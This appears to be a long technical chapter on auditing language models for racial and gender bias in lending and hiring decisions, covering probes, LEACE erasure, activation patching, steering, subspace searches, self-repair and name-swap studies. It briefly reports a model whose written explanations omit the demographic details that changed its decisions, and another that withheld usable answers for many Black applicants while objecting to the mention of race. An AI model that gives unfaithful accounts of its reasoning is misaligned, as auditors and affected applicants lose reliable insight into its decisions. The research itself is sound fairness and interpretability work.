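Elazar and Goldberg's best-known result concerns a probe that failed. They retrained their networks against an *adversary*, a classifier that tries to predict race from the network's activations while the network learns to defeat it. The network minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adversary}},$$

where each $L$ is an error and $\lambda$ sets how much the network gains from the adversary's mistakes. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary for the emoji network was right 49.0 per cent of the time, so race seemed to have gone.

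The researchers then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same tweets. It was right 56.0 per cent of the time, and 59.7 per cent on tweets not used in the adversarial training. For the network that predicted mentions, the figure was 63.1 per cent. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties did not reliably lower the classifier's accuracy. Using five adversaries at once reduced the emoji figure to 54.8 per cent, still above chance.

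Rare words may be part of the explanation. The tweets that new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than the others, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that those words appeared too rarely in training for the network to learn to hide what they reveal. The adversary may also have done worse because it had to learn from a network that kept changing to defeat it, while the new classifier learned from a fixed one. Either way, a lender that trained its model like this could truthfully report that its own race detector had failed, but the report would be very weak evidence that the model ignores race.

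A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong layer. In Van Koevering and Field's study, the probes did no better than chance on the model's first representation of the words, but distinguished the styles with 96.2 per cent accuracy one layer later. An auditor who probed only the first representation would have found nothing, even though the text already contained the words needed to tell the styles apart, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?".

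A probe's result also depends on where in the text the activations come from. Van Koevering and Field averaged each layer's activations over the whole request before training the probe. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activations at earlier words cannot reflect a name that appears at the end. Averaging therefore mixes a few positions that could reveal the name with many that could not, which may be why the probe reached only 71.7 per cent on names stated outright in the request. In an applicant's letter, a surname or the name of a church might appear just once. An auditor should probe the activations at and after such words, as well as the average.

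A probe trained on a small sample can also miss the attribute, as the earlier calculation for 200 people showed. Before relying on a null result, an auditor can add artificial group differences of known sizes to the recorded activations and see how large a difference must be for the probe to detect it.

Finally, the layer may not encode the attribute linearly, as with the two neurons whose activations have the same sign for one group and opposite signs for the other. A probe with a hidden layer can find that pattern, but it needs more data than a linear probe and could still miss a more complicated pattern.

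### What linear erasure guarantees

Some methods go further and remove whatever a linear probe could find. The best understood is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, under log loss or any other convex measure of error, if and only if every neuron has the same average activation in every group.

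If a linear probe can detect the attribute at all, at least one neuron's average activation must differ between the groups. An auditor with unlimited data who counted every difference, however small, could therefore detect any signal a linear probe could use by checking neurons one at a time. Real searches miss some of these signals because their samples are small and they ignore differences below a cut-off.

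LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, as measured by the average squared distance. For an attribute with two groups, the formula comes down to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\delta$ is the difference between the group averages and $w$ is the direction of the best linear probe. In other words, LEACE estimates a person's group with the probe and subtracts the matching share of the group difference. Take the earlier pair of neurons $h_1 = z + a$ and $h_2 = z$, where $z$ is the size of the loan and $a$ is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. LEACE turns them into $z + \bar{a}$ and $z$, where $\bar{a}$ is the first group's share of applicants. The loan size survives intact and the group disappears.

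LEACE guarantees that every linear score has the same average in each group, but not that the same share of each group will pass a lender's cut-off. In the earlier example, two neurons agree in sign for one group and disagree for the other. Each has the same average in both groups, so LEACE would leave them unchanged. If the lender approves everyone for whom $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1, it will approve half of the first group and nobody from the second, a gap of 50 percentage points, even though the layer fully meets the LEACE condition.

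The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe trained to its optimum on those data will have an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so an auditor who presents that figure as evidence has confirmed only the arithmetic. The averages may differ slightly for new people, and a later layer may turn a non-linear trace into a linear one. Belrose and colleagues' concept scrubbing procedure applies LEACE to each layer in turn.

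He and colleagues found a less obvious gap in the guarantee. Suppose a lender erases group from a layer that still predicts default, and group B defaults more often than group A. Let $m_1$ be the average of some linear score among people who default and $m_0$ its average among people who repay. If these averages were the same for both groups, the overall averages of A and B would differ by

$$(\pi_B - \pi_A)(m_1 - m_0),$$

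where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the default rates. Erasure forces the overall difference to zero. Since the default rates differ, either $m_1 = m_0$, in which case the score no longer predicts default, or the groups' averages must differ among people with the same outcome. A layer that keeps its linear signal for default must therefore reveal group to a linear probe that looks only at defaulters, or only at people who repaid.

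With default rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the leak can be small. If the score separates defaulters from repayers by 2 standard deviations, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the groups is enough to balance the averages. With rates of 10 and 60 per cent, the difference would have to be 1 standard deviation. A study by He and colleagues found the effect in hospital X-rays after erasing the presence of a chest tube from a model's activations. Chest tubes are strongly associated with a collapsed lung, the diagnosis the activations were meant to support. After erasure, an attacker trying to detect chest tubes did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis. An auditor could have taken that as a sign of success, but the attacker could still tell which patients had a tube among those with the same diagnosis.

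### When weaker representation came with more bias

Even if an audit shows that one model represents race less than another does, the first model may be more racially biased. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Llama 3. In *Aligned but Blind*, they compared base models, trained only to continue text, with aligned models, which the developer had trained further to be helpful and avoid harm.

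The 9,232 prompts were either explicit or implicit. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, black is more related to a revolver and white to a wallet. Implicit prompts gave the model the two objects and told it to write "black" or "white" after each. In the 70-billion-parameter version, alignment cut the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. On implicit prompts, a model with no preference would pair "black" with the negative word half the time. The base model did so 64.1 per cent of the time and the aligned model 91.4 per cent.

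Sun and colleagues used the version with 8 billion parameters to test how the models represented the two words. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" into a new prompt about whether a placeholder referred to race or colour. They then measured how much the copy raised the probability of each answer, averaged over layers, and subtracted the figure for race from the figure for colour, so a positive score means that the model favoured colour. On implicit prompts the aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt explicitly defined the words as colours. The base model scored −0.022, so it favoured neither meaning strongly. With typical Black and white names in place of the two words, the aligned model scored −0.345. It could therefore represent race, but did not do so when the words were ambiguous.

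Strengthening the racial meaning of "black" and "white" reduced the bias. The researchers replaced the aligned model's activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". The share of biased answers to implicit prompts fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent, with the largest effects in early layers. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of the words as racial. The share fell to 42.3 per cent when they fine-tuned only the early layers, and to 58.7 per cent when they fine-tuned only the late ones.

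An auditor who searched both models for race on these prompts would have found less of it in the aligned model, and might have certified that model even though it was the more biased one. This is consistent with the rule that a layer with no trace of an attribute cannot produce a gap, because the aligned model still clearly distinguished "black" from "white". It lacked the racial reading of the words, but its answers depended only on the distinction, just as the lender's decisions depended only on the neighbourhood unit.

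To explain their result, Sun and colleagues propose that recognising race activates a model's safety guardrails, which suppress the biased answer. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, since the larger aligned model gave biased answers only 38.5 per cent of the time when the implicit prompts used names. But names differ from colour words in other ways. "Black" has negative associations as a colour, and the larger model was just as biased (93.6 per cent) when the prompt told it to treat the words purely as colours. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, so a sceptic could say the implicit test partly measures attitudes to colours.

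The guardrails are the weakest part of the explanation, since the researchers never measured whether any became active. They also ran the interventions on the smaller model, which gave biased answers to 61.1 per cent of explicit prompts before any change. If recognising race reliably triggered guardrails in that model, explicit prompts should have triggered them. Two results support the explanation, however. With explicit prompts, the smaller model also did not clearly favour race or colour, scoring 0.005, and fine-tuning its early layers cut its explicit bias to 11.5 per cent.

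The interventions may have worked for other reasons. Replacing activations removes their original information, and without the information from the two words, a model's answers will drift towards 50 per cent, as they did here. The stronger effect in early layers does not rule this out, because by the late layers information from the two words has already spread to the rest of the prompt. The fine-tuning examples discussed disparities and bias at work, so they may have trained the model to be careful about race as well as to recognise it. Sun and colleagues report no comparison with activations from a phrase about colour or from an unrelated sentence, which would show how much of the fall comes from disruption alone.

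## Changing the internal signal to see whether decisions change

To find out whether a model uses information that a probe can read, an auditor has to change that information inside the network, hold everything else fixed and see whether the decisions change.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose two mortgage applications differ only in the applicant's name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. In *activation patching*, the auditor runs the network on one application but replaces some of its activations with those the network produced on the other. If the auditor copies an entire layer, and every route to the decision passes through that layer, the network gives the same decision as on the other application. Copying only one neuron or direction shows how much of the difference between the two decisions depends on that part.

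Ablation replaces the signal with a fixed value, and the result can depend on which value is used. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for the application with the Black name and 8 for the one with the white name. Setting it to zero moves the activation for the Black name by 10, five times as far as changing the name would, and later layers may never have received a zero from this neuron. Setting it to 9, the midpoint, removes the difference between the two applications and keeps the neuron within its usual range.

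Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such interventions on one scale. If an intervention sets an activation to $v$, its dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the two applications and $\Delta$ is the other application's value minus this one's. Leaving the neuron alone is a dose of 1, the midpoint is 0, and the other application's value is −1. In the example, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −9.

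The scale matters because effects at extreme doses can poorly predict effects at ordinary ones. Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models that judged whether statements were true. Between 1 and −1, the contributions of most of the later neurons and directions they examined changed almost linearly with the dose. Beyond −1, the response levelled off.

If an auditor steers with the average difference between the two kinds of application, a strength of 1 changes the activations about as much as changing the name does. A strength of $\alpha$ corresponds to an average dose of $1 - 2\alpha$.

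### Equal approvals, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, used steering to look for hidden racial bias in Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. They tested the model on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

The model approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one. If names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance 83 per cent of the time. The standard error of the gap is about 0.3 percentage points, so the true gap could plausibly be from half a point in favour of Black names to three-quarters of a point in favour of white ones. The model's confidence in its decisions did not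 differ significantly between the groups either.

The activations did differ. At the last position in the text, the length of the average difference vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann describe this as the model amplifying a demographic signal. But the vector was about 1 per cent of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly in proportion to the activations.

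The steering test used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 of the applications with white names. The researchers added the difference vector to the activations for those 32 at strengths from 5 to 40. At a strength of 40 in layers 18 to 24, almost all the approvals became denials.

Tripathy and Buckmann found nothing comparable when they searched the model's SAE features. They examined SAEs with about 16,000 features at four layers, and the features that differed most between the groups had no evident connection with race. They suggest that the information is spread over many features or that the SAEs were too small to isolate it, and they warn that audits of such features may offer "a false sense of security". Names probably did not affect these decisions, but the evidence for that is the equal approvals rather than the failed search. The search would also have failed if the model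 had been discriminating through a signal that the SAEs could not isolate.

### Potential use and ordinary use

A signal has an *ordinary use* if it affects decisions at the values it takes on real applications, and a *potential use* if it would affect them at some other value. Suppose $r$ is 1 for Black names and 0 for white names, a neuron computes $\max(0, r - 5)$, and the loan score subtracts the neuron's output. The neuron outputs zero for every real applicant, so $r$ doesn't change their scores. But if an auditor adds 40 to $r$ for a white applicant, the neuron outputs 35 and the applicant's score falls by 35.

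The steering in the mortgage study was far outside the ordinary range. A strength of 40 is a dose of −79 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale, and adds a vector about 40 per cent as large as the activations themselves. Even a strength of 5, the weakest tested, is a dose of −9. Changing the name is the natural test at a strength of 1, and it changed the decision in 22 of 1,500 pairs, with no clear preference for either group. The steering therefore shows that the signal can affect decisions, but the equal approvals suggest that names did not matter in this task.

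An intervention of ordinary strength can also activate parts of the network that real inputs never activate. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four activations and a neuron that computes $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$. Inputs from class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs from class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The neuron outputs zero for all four. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it once to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the neuron outputs 0.5. In their network, this output alone switches the decision to class A. The researcher sees the predicted result, but the network produced it through a neuron that is never active for real members of class A.

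Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention move the activations of real language models outside their natural distribution. They stress that this shift can be harmless and does not by itself invalidate a result.

One safeguard is to compare the race vector with a control vector. Tripathy and Buckmann computed difference vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group and found that steering with them reversed far fewer decisions than steering with the race vector. But the control vectors were also much shorter, so they changed the model's activations less at the same steering strength. The researchers did not rescale them to match, and they do not report a test with random vectors of the same length as the race vector. The comparison therefore shows that the model's activations differ more between racial groups than within them, but not that a change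 in a racial direction reverses decisions more easily than an equally large change in another direction.

The same problem applies to their test of whether the signal in late layers still affects decisions. They added the difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 to the activations at layer 24, where steering worked well. The vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at a strength of only 10. But that vector is much longer than the one from layer 24, so adding it at the same strength changes the activations much more.

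Steering changed decisions mainly from approval to denial. Adding the vector to approved applications with white names turned them into denials, but subtracting it from approved applications with Black names had little effect. Neither operation turned many denials into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this asymmetry as a hidden directional bias. The length of the vector cannot explain it, because adding and subtracting the vector change the internal signal by the same amount. However, any direction that lowers the score will turn approvals into denials when added and leave them unchanged when subtracted, even if it is unrelated to race. The lack of new approvals may mean only that most denied applications were far from the threshold.

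Results from two other models make the bias harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-14B also approved the groups equally, but steering mostly changed its decisions on applications with Black names, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma, and worked best in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable reversals. The researchers had blocked every answer except "A" and "B", so even a broken model would have returned a decision. At the layers where steering had an effect, those two answers together received less than half of the model's probability, so the model had largely stopped answering the question. Anyone who repeats the test needs to check those probabilities before counting a reversal.

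Tripathy and Buckmann also show that someone who controls the model can deliberately make it discriminate, so equal approvals in one test do not guarantee equal treatment in every use.

### The same model in a more realistic setting

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that several models, including Gemma-3-12B, used race and gender when deciding whether to interview job applicants. The study gave the models résumés that were identical except for names and pronouns. With a simple prompt that warned against bias, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. When the prompt kept the warning but added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. These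 consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

The models' written explanations did not reveal this. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model, changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's demographic details changed. None of its explanations for those decisions mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the four open models. They used a separate set of artificial prompts to find a direction $u$ for race and another for gender, each based on the difference between two groups' average activations. At every layer and every position in the text, they replaced the activations $v$ with

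$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u,$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the groups along that direction. The edit gives everyone the same value on the direction, halfway between the groups, which corresponds to a dose of 0. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

This is better evidence than steering at a strength of 40 that the model ordinarily uses the signal, because the gap existed before the researchers intervened and shrank when they removed a naturally occurring difference. But the edit also lowered Gemma-3-12B's score on a general knowledge test from 73.2 to 69.5 per cent and raised the share of candidates it accepted in the realistic setting from 53.5 to 67 per cent. An earlier version of the method, which set the directions to zero, damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Karvonen and Marks do not compare their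 edit with similar edits along random directions, so some of the reduction in the gap could come from general disruption.

The steering test also revealed little about ordinary bias. Steering Gemma-3-12B towards Black names made it deny mortgages, but the same model favoured Black candidates in hiring when realistic details were added to the task. The tasks differ, so the results do not contradict each other. But an auditor who used the steering result to predict which group the model would favour in hiring would have chosen the wrong one.

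Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict these gaps from SAE features. In models that seemed unbiased in simple tests, they looked for race and gender features with a large estimated effect on the decision. Models with more such features tended to show larger gaps in realistic settings. Karvonen and Marks draw no firm conclusion, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis.

### Searching for the part with the largest effect

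A researcher can also have a program search for the part of the activations that represents race. Nguyen and Tan (2025) did this in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, using two small open models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models made admissions and hiring decisions about applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. Both models' decisions differed visibly by racial group, unlike those of Gemma-3-12B in the mortgage task.

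*Distributed alignment search* looks for a set of directions, or *subspace*, that affects the model's decision as the applicant's race does. It copies the activations in a candidate subspace from one applicant to another and compares the model's new decision with the one it gives when the name itself changes. It then adjusts the subspace to make the two decisions agree more often. For admissions, the best subspace in Gemma produced a matching decision 85 per cent of the time. It had 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions, far more than a single neuron.

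To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all groups. To measure bias, they gave the model the same qualifications with names from all four groups and calculated the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. They then averaged the standard deviations over profiles and multiplied by 100. The table shows the results for Gemma.

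| | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, original model | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% | 13.5 |
| Admissions, subspace averaged | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% | 5.8 |
| Hiring, original model | 63.8% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 69.5% | 8.6 |
| Hiring, subspace averaged | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 5.3 |
| Hiring, subspace deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

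Averaging cut the bias score by 57 per cent in admissions and 37 per cent in hiring. In admissions it also reversed the order of the groups' acceptance rates, leaving white applicants with the lowest. Deleting the subspace made the hiring model reject everyone, which produced a perfect bias score. Deleting a random subspace of the same size had the same effect, so a drop in measured bias means little unless the model can still perform the task.

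The subspace worked less well in other settings. When Nguyen and Tan used the admissions subspace on hiring decisions, averaging cut the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7, but deleting a random subspace cut it to 4.0. When they presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of sentences, averaging reduced acceptance rates to between 1 and 5 per cent. When the profiles stated race outright, averaging the subspace worked hardly better than averaging the whole layer. In LLaMA, averaging reduced the bias in admissions by 32 per cent but did not work for hiring. An auditor who finds a race subspace using one application form therefore cannot assume that it will still work after the lender redesigns the form.

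Searches of this kind can also exaggerate how much the model depends on the part they find. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of copying a learned part of a layer with the effect of copying the whole layer. For small changes, the effects of parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, copying everything in the last layer at the final position changed the model's judgement of a film review exactly as much as switching reviews did. Copying a single learned direction changed it three times as much, so the rest of the layer must have had an opposite effect about twice the size of the full effect.

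Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the search to match the whole layer's effect instead of using cross-entropy, the standard objective. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger effect even after it exceeds the whole layer's. Nguyen and Tan used cross-entropy too, but they counted matching decisions and then averaged the subspace, so it is unclear how much this problem affects their figures. If changing the name lowers a loan model's score by 2 points and copying a "race direction" lowers it by 6, the auditor should report 2 points as the effect of the name.

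The search may find a route that the model does not ordinarily use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that a direction that tracks the attribute but has no effect on the output can combine with a dormant direction that affects the output but normally hardly varies. Copying the combination then changes the output, although the model does not normally use the attribute in this way. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested this risk by planting hidden pathways in existing models, and found that trained interventions relied on them when they were easier to use. Moving the altered activations back into their natural range revealed only some of the pathways, and for one combination of model and task it revealed none.

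### Signals in one place and signals in many

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching to find where OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model, stores a patient's gender and race. When the model invented patients with multiple sclerosis, 94 per cent were women. The researchers copied activations from the word "Male" in a short sentence to the position where the model had just processed the disease name, which had the greatest effect at layer 18. The copied activations did not make the invented patients male at their original strength, but doubling their strength made all the patients male.

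In another version, the researchers copied activations from "preeclampsia", a condition of pregnancy, into a request for patients with colon cancer. They did not increase the strength of the activations, and the share of women still rose from 8 to 96 per cent.

Race was spread across more layers than gender. Patching had some effect at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, but no single layer mattered as much for race as layer 18 did for gender. Patching several neighbouring layers together had a stronger effect. An auditor who tested one layer at a time would therefore have found a clear effect for gender and a much weaker one for race.

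Ahsan and colleagues then used patching to test whether gender and race affected a medical judgement. They asked the model whether patients with anxiety were at risk of depression, and copied in the activations for a gender or race at double strength. The model classified women as at risk more often than men, by 3.5 percentage points, and Black patients more often than white patients, by 8.3 points. When the prompt stated the patient's gender or race instead, the gaps were 3.6 and 4.3 points. The patched result for race varied widely between prompts, so the difference between the two figures for race may not be real. But the lower figure is the better estimate of the gap in ordinary use, because it was measured without changing the activations.

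*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) separates how well a model represents groups from how much its answers depend on that representation. Robbani used Mistral-7B to predict how Americans from particular groups answer survey questions, and compared the distances between the model's internal representations of those groups with the differences between the groups' real answers. One *attention head*, a component that moves information from one position in the text to another, matched the real pattern to some extent for all six pairs of attributes tested, such as age with political party or race with religion.

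The model used this information very little. Replacing the group's entire identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2 per cent of the prediction error, so any internal intervention would probably have had little effect. Copying the activations of the accurate head alone never moved the answers significantly in the right direction, and for race and religion it moved them significantly in the wrong direction.

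Copying all 32 heads in the same layer did somewhat better. For race and political ideology, it produced 42 per cent of the effect of changing the whole identity. This was the only result that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Yet the model represented this pair less accurately than most, so an auditor who ablated only the components that represented groups best could easily have missed this effect. Robbani cautions that each test changed only one layer, so copies of the information in other layers could explain some of the null results.

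### When other parts compensate

Suppose $a$ is 1 for applicants from one racial group and 0 for the rest. One neuron outputs $u_1 = a$, and a later neuron, which also has access to $a$, outputs $u_2 = \max(0, a - u_1)$. The lender's score is

$$s - 5(u_1 + u_2),$$

where $s$ depends only on the applicant's finances. In the intact network $u_2$ is always zero, and everyone in the group loses 5 points through $u_1$. If the auditor ablates the first neuron, the second starts to output $a$ and the group still loses 5 points. Ablating the second neuron alone changes nothing, because its output was already zero. The auditor will see the effect of race only by ablating both.

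Language models show a similar effect, called *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was removed, another compensated by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same behaviour in several models, but the repair was imperfect, since removing an attention head still caused a small but noticeable change in the output.

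*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known case in GPT-2 small. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model has to predict "Mary". Three attention heads contribute heavily to this prediction. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all 11 does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

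Gong and colleagues proved that measuring components one at a time in an intact network may not distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They instead remove the main components first, then measure how much the effect of each remaining component grows. This identified the eight backup heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. But an auditor who has found no unit for race doesn't know which main components to remove, so can't apply this method.

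Removing one component can also fail to change a decision because each component contributes only a small part of the effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports tests on models that answer questions about images. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed some of the answers, and in 85.5 per cent of those cases no single head's removal changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3 per cent, because one head accounted for most of the group's effect. Even when removing one head did not change the answer, it still shifted the models' preferences. An auditor should therefore record changes in a loan model's score as well as reversed decisions.

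Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair differently, arguing that many of the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the signal before it was removed. Of the 81 later neurons and directions they tested, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. They could also test ten heads on the GPT-2 task that Gong and colleagues studied, and seven of them opposed the signal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that backups are inactive until the signal is removed.

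The two explanations have different consequences for an audit. Suppose one neuron lowers Black applicants' scores by 3 points and a counterweight always restores 2, for a net loss of 1 point. Ablating the first neuron also removes the counterweight's response, so scores rise by 1 point, which is the correct overall effect of race through that neuron. With a dormant backup, the same test would show no effect even if the applicants were losing 5 points. The auditor can distinguish the two by ablating only the later neuron, which will lower Black applicants' scores by 2 points if it is a counterweight and change nothing if it is a dormant backup.

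Ahsan and Wallace ablated every race feature they had identified, but this hardly reduced the effect of race on medical judgements. Compensation may explain this result too. They suggest that race was mixed up with medical concepts, which would also produce it.

### Removing race and leaving the proxies

Even if an auditor removes a race direction completely and nothing compensates, the gap between groups may remain, because the direction depends on which applications the auditor compared to find it. Tripathy and Buckmann's pairs differ only in the name, so their vector reflects what the model computes from names and will miss anything the model separately computes from an address.

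In the earlier lending example, the network gives residents of neighbourhood N a predicted risk of 8.9 per cent and everyone else 6.4 per cent, and the lender rejects anyone above 8 per cent. Suppose the network now also receives names, and adds half a point to the predicted risk of anyone whose name suggests group B. Members of B then have a predicted risk of 9.4 per cent in N and 6.9 per cent elsewhere. Removing the signal from names lowers both figures by half a point but changes no decisions. The lender still approves 80 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B, because neighbourhood determines who is above the 8 per cent cutoff.

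The auditor could instead compare the average activations of the lender's real applicants from A and B. The resulting direction would include the neighbourhood unit, because people in B are far more likely than people in A to live in N. Removing this direction would close the gap, but if people in N are more likely to default, the lender would lose a useful predictor.

Editing a direction derived from names can sometimes remove the effect of a proxy as well. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from some résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Some models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and editing the race direction also reduced this gap to below 2.5 points. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, but there is no obvious reason why an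 edit based on names would remove the effects of those differences. More likely, the models had converted the college into the same internal signal for race that they compute from a name.

A lending network might do the same with a postcode, or it might use the postcode directly, as in the neighbourhood example. The auditor can test for either by removing the direction based on names and then changing only the postcode on a set of applications. If the decisions still change, the postcode affects them by a route that the edit did not remove, which could be a second copy of the race signal or a response to the place itself.

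## Measuring outcomes by group: name swaps and estimated race

An auditor can also change the name or postcode on an application and compare the decisions, without looking inside the model. Economists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a typically white or typically Black name. Résumés with white names received about 50 per cent more callbacks. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

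An auditor can run the same application through a model as often as necessary, whereas an employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious. Reusing applications also makes small gaps easier to detect. Suppose a model approves about 90 per cent of applications, but its approval rate is 1.3 percentage points lower for Black names than for white ones. If the auditor puts Black names on 1,000 applications and white names on 1,000 different ones, the standard error of the gap is about 1.3 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Suppose the auditor instead submits each of 1,000 applications under both a Black name and a white name, and the decision differs in 31 pairs, 22 against the Black name and 9 in its favour. The gap is still 1.3 points, but the standard error is below 0.6 points.

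### Mortgages and teaching jobs

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on mortgage decisions. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real American applications, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. When the application stated the borrower's race, the model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A white applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to lower the chance of approval by the same amount. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points.

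A lender is unlikely to tell its model an applicant's race, so the researchers repeated the test with names instead. The approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the difference in interest rates to 0.10 points. In another version, they gave only the applicant's city, choosing the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents in each state. The model suggested rates 0.06 points higher for applicants from the city with the larger share, and the difference in approvals was not statistically significant. But the city was a weak signal of race, since in twelve states the two cities' shares of Black residents differed by less than 5 points.

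Bowen and colleagues also gave applications with a stated race to seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approvals varied more across models, partly because one small model approved everyone. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly all white applicants but for only 74 per cent of Black applicants. When it gave no usable answer, it often objected to the mention of race. An auditor who dropped the unusable answers would have missed that difference.

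A lender could defend the higher rates if Black borrowers were more likely to fall behind on payments. To check this, the researchers matched approved loans with records of later payments and found no significant racial difference in delinquency. The model suggested higher rates for Black borrowers when the researchers included race, but when they withheld it, the suggested rates showed no racial gap after they accounted for credit risk.

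The result depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the difference in rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling it to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the difference in rates. A lender that changes its prompt after an audit therefore needs a new audit. The models date from early 2024, and Gemma-3-12B showed no approval gap between names in the mortgage test described in the previous section.

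In hiring, the gap can favour minority applicants. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had eight language models rate the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. The pattern persisted when the researchers replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. Karvonen and Marks's later hiring tests, described in the previous section, found gaps in the same direction.

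Besides swapping names, Gaebler and colleagues changed pronouns, titles and colleges, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They also asked the models to state each candidate's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended ones more than 90 per cent of the time. Without such a check, a null result could mean that the model did not associate the chosen names with any group.

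### Dialect

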